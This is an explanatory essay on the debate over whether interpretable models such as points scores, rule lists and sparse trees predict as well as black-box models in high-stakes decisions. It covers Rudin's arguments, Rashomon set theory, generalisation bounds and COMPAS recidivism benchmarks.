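# The Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff and the Ethical Case for Simple Models

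## What the dispute is about

The accuracy-interpretability tradeoff is the belief that a predictive model simple enough for people to read will usually predict less accurately than one too complex to read. Statisticians and computer scientists have held some version of it for decades. The belief matters in practice because a bank, hospital or court that accepts it will expect more mistakes if it chooses a readable model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the most prominent of a group of researchers who argue that for many decisions about people, readable models make almost no more mistakes than complex ones. They also argue that readable models are fairer and make their owners more accountable, and that institutions should therefore use them wherever a mistake can seriously harm someone. Some critics doubt the accuracy claim outside certain kinds of data. Others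 accept it but deny that a readable formula makes a decision more just.

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to make a forecast. A computer fits the model to past cases by adjusting it until its outputs come close to a recorded outcome, called the target. The target may differ from what the decision-maker cares about. For example, a lender wants to know whether a loan is worth making, but its files show only who fell behind on payments. A model's functional form is its mathematical shape, which is separate from the data behind it and how people use it. Most of the dispute concerns tabular data, meaning rows and columns in which each column represents something specific, such as age or income. Photographs are the usual contrast, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

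An inherently interpretable model is one whose structure a suitable person can read and follow. People cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The argument is about high-stakes decisions, which affect someone's freedom, health or livelihood. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by Rudin and a colleague, machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements. One more error hardly matters in those tasks, but even one may be too many in a high-stakes decision.

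### One loan decision in four forms

Suppose a lender wants to predict which borrowers will fall ninety days behind on payments within two years. One applicant spends 45% of their income on debt payments, missed one payment in the past year, has been in their current job for 14 months and has less than a month's income in savings. The table shows four invented models the lender might use.

| Form | The whole model | This applicant |
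|---|---|---|
| Points score | Debt payments above 40% of income: 2 points. Any missed payment in the past year: 2. Under two years in the job: 1. Savings above three months' income: minus 2. Refuse at 4 or more. | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5: refuse |
| Three-rule list | If two or more missed payments, refuse. Otherwise, if debt payments exceed 40% of income and savings are below one month's income, refuse. Otherwise, if under six months in the job, refuse. Otherwise lend. | The rule on debt and savings applies: refuse |
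| Small tree | Any missed payment? If no, refuse only when debt payments exceed 50% of income. If yes, refuse when they exceed 40%; at or below that, refuse only applicants with under a year in the job. | Yes, then 45%: refuse |
| Additive model | Start at −3.0. Add the height of four curves, one each for debt payments, missed payments, time in the job and savings. Convert the total to a probability and refuse above 25%. | −3.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.6, a 35% risk: refuse |

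(The additive model's total is on a logarithmic scale, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns it into a probability.)

Now suppose the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. With the points score, the applicant can redo the sum, get 3, and show that the lender should have made the loan. The tree gives the same result, because the limit on debt payments is 50% when there is no missed payment. The additive model does too, because its curve for missed payments is at zero when there are none, which lowers the risk to 20%. The correction doesn't change the rule list's decision, which was based on high debt and low savings. An applicant who can read the list knows to ask how the lender measured savings instead of disputing the missed payment.

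The points score has only 16 possible combinations of answers, so a regulator could check every one before the lender makes any loans. A loan officer who knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month can see that no item covers future income. An analyst might notice a feature of the additive model's curve for debt payments that makes no sense, such as a dip at 60%.

More complex models do not allow this. A boosted ensemble adds up hundreds of small trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. A random forest grows many trees on varied versions of the data and takes a majority vote. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and non-linear steps, often with many thousands of weights. Someone with access to such a model can still change one entry and rerun it to see whether the result flips. But the effect of that entry may depend on all the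 others, so the answer for one applicant may not hold for the next. In an additive model, by contrast, the effect of one input never depends on another. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern additive model fitted by boosting, is a slight exception because it may include a few interactions between two inputs.

The simple forms look like rules of thumb, but a computer can derive them from data too. For rule lists, one method searches for the list that minimises

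(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01 a further rule survives only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, and programs that do it rely on theorems that rule out most of them unexamined. A points score is a linear model, one that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with the weights held to small whole numbers. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, is a linear model whose total passes through the same conversion to a probability as in the table.

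Comparisons of accuracy in this field often use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the lender, an AUC of 0.75 means that, given one borrower who later fell behind and one who did not, the model rates the first as the higher risk three times in four. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The accuracy gap is the difference in performance on new cases between the best black-box model and the best inherently interpretable one. If those two models reach 0.76 and 0.75, the gap is 0.01, which means the black-box model ranks one more such pair in a hundred correctly. AUC measures only ranking, so it does not depend on where the lender sets the threshold for refusal or which borrowers bear the errors.

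### Breiman's dilemma

The classic statement of the tradeoff is Leo Breiman's essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). It contrasted statisticians who model how nature produces the data with a newer community that cared only about predicting well. Breiman, a statistician who had helped invent both decision trees and random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, and advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

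His evidence was a comparison of single trees with forests on ten data sets, and the gains varied a great deal. The forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on a set of letters to classify, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. On a set of glass samples, where both methods erred often, it cut the error from 30.4% to 22.0%, so the forest's benefit was not limited to problems where near-perfect prediction was possible.

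Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman compared forests with poor examples of simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 procedure that picks one split at a time and never searches for the best tree overall, so the B he gave trees for prediction is a grade for CART and may not apply to trees in general. His other simple model was linear, which forces predicted risk to rise or fall with age in a straight line. Rudin knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where that would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for instance, should fall with age and then level off, as an additive model allows. The objection is fair and implies that Breiman overstated the gap in accuracy, but how much of the gap better simple models would close has to be measured.

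### Rudin's argument of 2019

Breiman's advice to predict first and understand later became a research field, which Rudin (2018) set out to stop in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in May 2019, and later writers cite it as Rudin (2019).

She starts with post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after a model has given its output. Often that method is to fit a simple model that imitates the complex one. She reasons that the imitation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the original. An imitation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Even when the outputs agree, the imitation may have reached them differently. Most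 models of reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, which makes them possible proxy variables, meaning neutral-looking inputs that are linked to a protected characteristic. A second model could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well from race, and its user would wrongly tell a defendant "you are high risk because you are black" when the original calculation did not use race.

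This is a strong objection to imitations and a weaker one to other kinds of explanation. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point to counterfactual explanations, such as "with $5,000 less debt you would have qualified". A separate procedure generates these, but they can be completely true of the model, though only for the one case. Rudin objected to them for a different reason, which is that several may hold at once (less debt, or a better-paid job) and the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

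She turns next to errors that secrecy and complexity hide. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Many of these errors will be harmless, but nobody outside the company can tell which. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge who cannot see that may not know to allow for it. The seller profits from the score but does not suffer the consequences when it is wrong.

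Part of this argument is against secrecy and has little to do with functional form. Rudin herself says COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. Publication would end the secrecy without changing the model, although the 130 entries would remain.

The last step is that institutions give up little by using simple models. Rudin wrote that on tabular data with meaningful columns, complex and simple methods usually perform about the same once the analyst has prepared the data properly. One of her examples was a three-rule list that performed as well as COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain the model. Her team entered an additive model instead, found no difference in performance, and won a prize.

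She also drew on earlier work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gain came when people read the models and then found and repaired faults in the data. This is good evidence for reading a model while building it, but weaker evidence about the accuracy gap, since someone could also have fitted a black box to the repaired data.

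Rudin explains why simple models do so well using the Rashomon set, the set of all models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best model's error. Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The four loan models, which agree on the applicant but disagree on what would have reversed the refusal, would be an example if they erred about equally often. If a great many different models are nearly equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. Rudin offered this in 2019 as a reason to expect accurate simple models, while the formal work was still in progress.

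She therefore proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. She accepted that some application might need a black box but said she had not come across one. She also admitted that simple models take more computing and expert time.

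### Her position in 2026

By 2026 the accuracy claim centred on noise. Two loan applicants may have identical files, but one later loses a job and defaults. No model can tell them apart. The more often this happens, the harder it is to distinguish a real, complicated pattern from chance, and the more models end up nearly tied in accuracy. In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that data on loans, criminal risk and many health problems are too noisy to support complex models, and that she and her collaborators now had proofs of this under general conditions. Images are different because, as Rudin had put it the year before, a picture with a chair in it always has a chair in it. Neural networks are far ahead on images.

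She limits the claim herself. She told AIhub that black boxes are generally fine for advertising or for labelling pictures of dogs, and for jobs such as outlining organs on a scan, where a person can correct the result. She does not think anyone yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models.

Within that boundary she sometimes makes sweeping claims. In Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, an undated interview, she called the tradeoff false for high-stakes settings and said that interpretable models had done as well or better in every application she had studied, including mammography. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of her keynote at an analytics conference in the spring, makes a slightly weaker claim about mammography, that her team's simpler model for predicting breast cancer performed "nearly as well" as the black box. The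 difference may be tiny, but even a tiny difference should be quantified when predicting cancer. At the same conference, she told policymakers that where outcomes are uncertain, institutions have no justification for defaulting to black boxes if interpretable models perform just as well.

She makes two points about fairness. The first is that "you can't have fairness without interpretability", as she told Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box* in 2022. She repeated this to Gulan, adding that one cannot properly detect bias in a model one cannot read. That seems too strong, because an auditor with the outputs and the outcomes can compare error rates between groups without seeing the formula, though reading it helps to find out why the rates differ. The second point, which she made to both AIhub and the INFORMS audience, is that when many models are equally good, an institution can choose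 one that also meets a fairness constraint. This seems right, but it is an argument for looking at many models, and an institution could choose among black boxes on the same grounds. She argued more broadly in the ACM ByteCast podcast episode *Cynthia Rudin* that interpretability is a foundation of trustworthy and ethical AI.

### Two claims that can come apart

The accuracy claim is that inherently interpretable models predict as well as complex ones, or nearly so. The ethical claim is that they better serve fairness, accountability and similar goals. Advocates tend to make the claims together, and they do support each other, since even a small ethical benefit is enough to justify choosing a simple model if it loses no accuracy. But either claim could be true without the other. A lender's points score might match the accuracy of the best neural network and still predict a bad target, say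 because the lender chased late payers in some districts and overlooked them in others. Or an interpretable model might be less accurate but still worth using because refused applicants could catch its mistakes.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton saw the demand for readable models as a sign of this second kind of concern. People ask for more than a test score because accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that decisions are acceptable, for example that they do not discriminate by race. Lipton also argued that explanations meant to help people contest decisions must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and that there must be some way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. Contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to get a decision corrected, therefore takes more than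 a published formula. A lender that prints its points score on every refusal letter but gives applicants no way to dispute it meets only the first of these requirements.

### What "interpretable" means

Both claims assume that people can tell which models are interpretable, but Rudin herself says there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability. Usually, an interpretable model is one whose form someone has constrained to make it useful to a person or consistent with what experts know. The right constraint differs from field to field.

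Lipton went further and argued that the word "interpretability" covers several different ideas. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. One can prove that training will settle on a single solution for a linear model, but generally not for a neural network. Post hoc explanations are separate from all three, and may be useful without revealing how the model works. On this analysis, linear models, rule lists and trees are not automatically interpretable.

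A linear model with hundreds of inputs can be hard to interpret. If a lender's model has 300, checking one applicant means 300 multiplications, or 50 minutes at ten seconds each, so for most purposes the model is no longer simulatable by hand. The weights are still visible, but reading them one at a time can mislead. Suppose four inputs describe late payment: the number of missed payments in the past 3 months (weight +0.6), in the past 12 months (−0.2) and in the past 24 months (+0.1), and the number of months since the last one (−0.02 per month). A borrower whose last missed payment was 30 months ago now misses another, and a month later all four inputs have changed. The counts add 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1, and the drop in months since the last missed payment, from 30 to 1, adds 0.58, for a total of 1.08. A reader who looks only at the −0.2 will conclude that missing payments lowers the risk. In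 Lipton's real-life example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

However, a model too large for almost anyone to understand can still make individual decisions that the people affected can understand. Rudin describes a lender whose model consists of many alternative grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". Even if the list has hundreds of grounds, any one that applies to an applicant is a complete and true reason for the refusal.

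The philosopher Tim Räz thinks that the variety Lipton describes is real but less of a problem than it seems. In *ML interpretability* (2024), he considers only how people come to understand the function that a model computes, not whether it describes the world correctly. With a linear model, they grasp the form of the function, and once they know how the output responds to a change at one point, they know how it responds everywhere. With a tree, they grasp how it divides applicants into groups, but they can't infer its behaviour in one group from its behaviour in another. In the loan tree above, a rise in debt payments from 42% to 45% of income makes no difference to anyone, while a rise from 39% to 41% can lead to rejection for an applicant with a missed payment but doesn't affect one without. With an additive model, they see from its form that the contributions add up, and then study each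 curve on a plot.

Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree. It falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets bigger, as the curves for single inputs get more complicated, and as inputs interact in more complex ways. These factors cannot be combined into one scale, because a small tree may contain complicated interactions and still be easy to follow. He compares this to mathematical proof, where methods differ from theorem to theorem but people can check each proof by clear criteria. His account is a convincing reply to the charge that the word is ill-defined, but it does less to settle whether interpretability is worth having. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is a goal or only a means to other goals.

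It also leaves open who the reader is. Sokol and Vogt, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, object that calling a model interpretable always assumes an observer, and that people generally have in mind an engineer or an expert in the field. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, but with practice they learn to treat familiar groups of items as one. A loan officer may therefore understand at a glance a scorecard that confuses an applicant who sees it once, when refused a loan. Even a small tree can mislead people. In an experiment Sokol and Vogt cite, people looking at a tree tended to pick the input at the top as the most important, which it need not be. In the loan tree, missed payments are at the top, but every decision also depends on debt payments.

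## Mathematical results on when a simple model can match a complex one

A lender that insists on a readable model excludes every model its readers cannot follow. Mathematicians call the set of models under consideration a class, and in the simplest theory a model's error is the share of cases it misclassifies. If a large class contains every model in a small one, its best model has an error no higher than that of the small class's best model, which is also in the large class. A lender with perfect knowledge of future cases could therefore never lower its error by restricting itself to readable models, and might raise it.

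That sounds like a proof of the tradeoff, but lenders do not know the future. They choose a model by its errors on past loans, and some models do well on past loans by luck. Statisticians therefore split the error of the chosen model in two:

error on new cases = lowest error achievable in the class + how far the chosen model falls short of it.

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in a class can achieve, and the estimation error is how much worse the model chosen from the training data does. Enlarging the class never raises the approximation error, but it often raises the estimation error because more models can fit the training data well by chance.

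### Luck and the size of the class

Suppose a points score has four yes-or-no items, a fixed threshold for refusal, and ten possible whole-number weights for each item, including zero. There are 10^4 such scores. With twelve items there are 10^12, and these include all the four-item scores, since a weight of zero removes an item.

For a single score picked in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the effect of luck. The chance that the score's error on new cases exceeds its error on n past cases by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). A lender that searches |F| scores for the best one gives luck |F| chances, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most |F| × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives the margin

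t = √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score in the class does at most t worse on new loans than on past ones. The table gives t for δ = 0.05.

| Past loans | Four items (10^4 scores) | Twelve items (10^12 scores) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.078 | 0.124 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0124 | 0.0046 |

With 1,000 past loans, the best twelve-item score has a better guarantee than the best four-item score only if its error rate on those loans is at least 4.6 percentage points lower. With 100,000 loans, a difference of half a percentage point is enough.

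These margins are bounds, not measured errors. The real shortfall may be far smaller, because the calculation allows for the worst case among the scores in the class and adds up their chances of going wrong as if no two ever went wrong together. It also assumes that new borrowers resemble past ones, which may not be true in a recession.

The margin depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is roughly the length of the description needed to pick out one model. That takes about 13 binary digits for a class of 10^4 scores and 40 for a class of 10^12. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines a class of interpretable functions by a limit on their complexity, and proves a bound on the class's size that grows exponentially with that limit. The margin therefore grows only with the square root of the description's length, so a somewhat longer scorecard widens the margin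 for luck only slightly.

A complex model can predict well even when its margin is wide. Some large neural networks fit every past case exactly, including those with wrong labels, and still do well on new ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a probabilistic guarantee of good prediction requires a simple class, but a model can predict well without such a guarantee. The bounds are therefore a reason to trust a simple model that has done well on past cases, but they are not evidence that a complex one will fail.

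### The price of insisting on a readable model

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, applied this reasoning to interpretability. Without defining the term, they assumed only that someone can sort the models in a class into readable and unreadable ones, and compared searching the whole class with searching only the readable models. Restricting the search leaves approximation error the same or raises it, but may lower estimation error. The restriction reduces accuracy if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls.

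Whether a readable model or a complex one is more accurate can depend on the amount of data. Suppose, as an invented example, that the lowest achievable error is 20% in the whole class of models and 22% among the readable ones. With 1,000 past loans, a lender that searches the whole class chooses a model with an error 5 points above the lowest in that class. If it searches only the readable models, the gap is 2 points, so the readable model has the lower error, 24% against 25%. With 100,000 loans, the gaps shrink to 0.5 and 0.2 points, and the complex model has the lower error, 20.5% against 22.2%.

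The same thing happens in many infinite classes, such as linear models with real-valued weights. For these classes, ln|F| is replaced by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the estimation error of the best-fitting model tends to zero as data accumulate, and only the difference in approximation error remains. A simple model can therefore outperform a complex one on a small data set, even if it would do worse on a large one. This matters for Rudin's claim because a national lender may have millions of files, while a hospital studying a rare disease may have a few hundred.

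Dziugaite and colleagues also describe how a complex class can have both a more accurate best model and a smaller estimation error. When a class contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to C/n instead of √(C/n), where C is the capacity of the class and n is the number of cases. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, the complex class has a capacity of 30 and the readable class has a capacity of 12. If only the complex class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error is around 0.03 and the readable class's is around 0.11, ignoring constants. This fits Rudin's exception for images, where there is little noise.

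Even when an accurate readable model exists, finding it may be hard. For example, a rule might have three grounds for refusal, each a list of conditions that must all hold. On the standard assumption that the complexity classes RP and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form, even when one fits the data perfectly. Yet a computer can efficiently learn an equivalent rule in a longer form, made up of many requirements that must all be met, each by satisfying at least one of three conditions. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 such requirements to choose from.

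That result concerns the worst case. Rudin reports that, in practice, modern programs find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even on large data sets. In a 2024 paper, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues describe a seven-leaf tree for the FICO credit data that a program found in 8.1 seconds.

The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues has limits, most of which they state. It treats readability as a yes-or-no judgement that everyone shares and must make without looking at the data used for fitting. Rudin's team in New York did the opposite when they used fitted models to repair the data, and the theory does not cover the benefit of doing so. The analysis does show that no general law connects readability and accuracy, because the tradeoff can appear, vanish or reverse.

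It also leaves the size of any loss unknown. The appliedAI Institute seminar presentation *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff?* calls the standard bounds "not very informative" on this point because they compare a model's error on past cases with its error on new ones. But a lender wants to compare its best readable model with the best model of any kind.

### Why many good models might include a simple one

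*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the tradeoff as arising when no interpretable model belongs to the set of accurate ones. Choosing an interpretable model then means losing some accuracy. On this definition, the dispute is about whether the set of accurate models includes an interpretable one. Researchers use Rashomon set theory to try to answer that question before anyone has searched for a simple model.

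Write L̂(f) for the error of model f on past cases and f̂ for the model in class F with the lowest such error. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set at tolerance θ as

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in the Rashomon set, |R(F, θ)| / |F|. For infinite classes, volumes replace the counts. Suppose the best of the 10,000 four-item scores misclassifies 25% of past loans and θ is 0.01. If 300 scores misclassify 26% or fewer, those 300 form the Rashomon set and the ratio is 3%. The true Rashomon set instead uses error on all future cases, so nobody can observe it.

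The tolerance that defines the Rashomon set allows some loss of accuracy. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), this loss is typically 1–3%, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr used 5% in their experiments. At 5%, a simple model proven to be in the set could still make up to five more errors per hundred decisions than the best model, and few lenders or doctors would consider the two equally accurate.

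Models in the set can differ greatly in how much they rely on each input. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues measured this on the FICO data by scrambling one input at a time. A boosted ensemble and an additive model performed about equally well, but scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the ensemble's loss by 18% and the additive model's by only 1%. Such variety makes it plausible that some good models are simple, though proving it takes further assumptions.

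One theorem in the 2019 paper assumes that the true Rashomon set of the complex class contains at least one model from the simple class. Under that assumption, searching only the simple class gives nearly the best result available from the complex class. Suppose a lender has 10^4 simple models, 100,000 past loans and a tolerance of one percentage point, and the lowest achievable error in the complex class is 25%. With 95% probability, the best simple model's error on past loans lies between 24.2% and 26.4%. The width of this range depends on the size of the simple class but not on the size of the complex class. The assumption is close to what the theorem's users would like to prove, and Semenova and her co-authors acknowledge that nobody can check it, because it concerns errors on future cases.

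To show how a large set could make the assumption likely, they suppose that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 almost certainly contains a good one, and the guarantee holds with 99% probability. They call this example artificial, and it is far from what they measured on real data. They estimated the ratio on 38 public data sets, using trees with seven layers of questions. The ratios they classed as large were around 10^−37 percent, or one tree in 10^39. At that rate, a random sample would need about 5 × 10^39 models to have a 99% chance of including a good one, so the simple class would not be small.

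Even if only a tiny fraction of decision trees are good, there can still be many good ones. A tree with seven layers of questions has room for 127 questions, and if each question uses one of 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10^165 possible trees. If one in 10^39 is good, there are about 10^126 good trees. But random sampling cannot explain why some of them are simple. To explain that, simple models must be spread through the class much more evenly than their number would suggest.

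Semenova and colleagues make this precise with a packing argument. They assume that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much the two models' outputs differ. They then place as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible, each centred on a good model. Each ball contains a different simple model because the balls do not overlap. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls and so contains more simple models. The argument also requires a smooth loss, so that nearby models have similar errors. Squared error on predicted probabilities can be smooth enough, but a count of wrong decisions is not, since a tiny change in a probability near the threshold can change a loan approval to a refusal.

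This argument depends mainly on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If so, the best complex model has one too, and a simple model that performs nearly as well exists even when the Rashomon set is small. The size of the set matters less. If the set contains a whole ball of radius δ, and the simple class has a member in every such ball, then the set must contain a simple model, even if δ is fairly large. A large set can therefore make up for a coarse simple class, but not for one whose models all lie far from the good ones.

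Rudin, Zhong and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a single decision tree to come close to a boosted ensemble in accuracy, because trees can approximate almost any function and any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that deeper tree may be too deep for any applicant to follow. If a hundred boosted trees each apply three tests to a case, the equivalent single tree may need to apply up to 300.

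*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a target rule using a given set of simple yes-or-no questions. It proves that exactly one of three things is true: the trees cannot imitate the rule to every desired accuracy; they can, but there is no limit on the depth they may need; or some fixed depth is enough for every data set and every level of accuracy.

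Their example is a rule that accepts points inside a circle. If the questions concern only horizontal position, trees fail because they cannot separate points directly above one another. If the questions can use straight lines at any angle, trees can approximate the circle, but they are likely to need more lines the closer the data crowd to its edge. If no data fall in a narrow band around the edge, a polygon can be drawn within the band, so a fixed number of lines is enough. That number depends on the width of the band and the number of inputs, and it can be large, so a model can count as interpretable in this theory and still be too long to read. Whether a tree can closely match a rule on a given set of loan data depends on where the borrowers fall.

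### The argument from noise

The 2019 paper did not explain why Rashomon sets should be large. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed that noise in the outcomes is a cause. In their account, noise makes errors more variable, which makes overfitting more likely. The analyst responds by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger share of the models in that class is good.

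Random errors in the recorded outcomes narrow the accuracy gap between a complex model and a simple one but don't close it. If each outcome is reversed at random with probability ρ, a model with error e has a measured error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. When ρ is 20%, a complex model's measured error rises from 10% to 26% and a simple model's rises from 15% to 29%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. At a tolerance of four points, this brings the simple model into the Rashomon set.

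The rest of the argument depends on limited data. In the example, the variance of the complex model's errors, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved a bound on overfitting that grows with the highest variance among the good models. With 10^4 good models and 1,000 cases, the rise in variance increases the bound from about 0.055 to 0.077. Their experiments suggest that overfitting also increases, which a higher bound alone does not prove. They added noise to four data sets and found that the gap between training and test accuracy widened for trees of a fixed depth. When they chose the depth by testing on held-out cases, noisier data led to shallower trees.

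The claim that the analyst will simplify is a prediction about human behaviour. An analyst who notices overfitting might instead switch to a random forest, which makes the predictions more stable but the model harder to interpret. Noise also led the researchers to choose fewer trees in boosted ensembles, but these smaller ensembles may still be black boxes. With a million past loans, the margin for the class of 10^12 scores is only 0.4 percentage points, so an analyst has little reason to simplify even if the outcomes are noisy.

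For the final step, the researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the Rashomon ratio falls as trees get deeper. One condition is that every leaf of every good tree classifies at least θn more cases correctly than incorrectly, where θ is the tolerance and n is the number of cases. Each leaf must therefore contain at least θn cases, so a good tree can have at most 1/θ leaves, which is 100 at a tolerance of 1% and 20 at 5%. The researchers consider the conditions typical in practice, and they found the same decline on 19 data sets.

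A high ratio is still weak evidence of accuracy, because the definition compares models only with the best in their own class. A class that consists of one useless model has a ratio of 100%. The analyst learns that the simpler class predicts well by testing it and finding that it does at least as well as the complex one, and that test measures the accuracy gap directly.

The paper's one direct proof that noise raises the ratio is for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The noise in that proof is in the inputs, such as mistyped incomes, not in the outcomes. The 2019 paper had shown that, for ridge regression, the volume of the Rashomon set does not depend on the outcomes, so a noisier record of who defaulted would not change it.

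Another, shorter argument does not depend on what the analyst does. Noise should make the good models disagree more, and a more varied set is more likely to include a simple model. Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved that the upper limit on this disagreement rises with noise. At a tolerance of 1%, good models can disagree on at most 13% of cases on average if the best model's error is 5%, and on at most 45% if it is 30%. They could not prove a matching lower limit. In experiments on 12 data sets, the number of good trees rose with noise on average. Disagreement also rose on most of the data sets, though it stayed about the same on the FICO data. The researchers say that experiments support the connection more than a tight set of theorems does.

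By 2025 Rudin was attaching two conditions to the conclusion that a simple model can match a complex one: there must be enough noise, and the simpler class of models must represent the complex class well enough. The conclusion is persuasive with these conditions, but how noisy a problem is depends on the inputs. Two borrowers with identical credit files may have very different bank transactions, and a lender that adds those transactions may find that some of the apparent noise was a pattern. The theory does not establish how complex that pattern is or whether an interpretable model can capture it.

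### What the mathematics leaves to measurement

To use the theory, an analyst has to estimate the size of the Rashomon set, which is difficult. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing all the set's members is generally intractable. Researchers therefore often sample the set or search it for models with particular properties, such as greater fairness. Even for small trees, a full list takes immense memory and time. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate method that is orders of magnitude faster and regularly recovers almost the whole set.

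Researchers who build the Rashomon set by training many models find only the good models that their training procedures reach, so they can miss a simple one. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore calls the result an empirical Rashomon set. The set is also measured on past cases, which are only a sample of the population. A theorem in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) deals with this by widening the tolerance, so that the set measured on the sample is likely to include the models that are good in the population. The guarantee depends on the number of cases and on an upper bound on the number of good models.

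Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest an easier test, running several standard algorithms to see whether they perform alike. In their experiments on 38 data sets, whenever the Rashomon ratio was large, five algorithms of differing complexity performed within about five percentage points of one another. The algorithms sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small, too. Similar results are therefore a good reason to look for a simple model, but they do not prove that one exists, and a tolerance of five points is too loose to establish that a simple model loses no accuracy.

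The only way to find the accuracy gap is to fit both kinds of model to the same data and test them on cases neither has seen. Detecting a small gap requires many test cases. If two models disagree on 10% of cases, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is about one percentage point with 1,000 test cases and a tenth of a point with 100,000. With only 1,000 cases, a lender could easily mistake a real loss of one point for a tie.

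## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy

### COMPAS against three rules and two inputs

The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a reoffending score whose formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of who was rearrested within two years. Rudin's team analysed these data with a program that searches for the best short rule list, and it found one with three rules. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, with roughly two in three predictions correct.

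Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). Police rearrested 45% of the 7,214 defendants in their data, so predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 55% of the time. COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time. A logistic regression with seven inputs was right 66.6% of the time, and one that used only age and the number of prior convictions was right 66.8% of the time.

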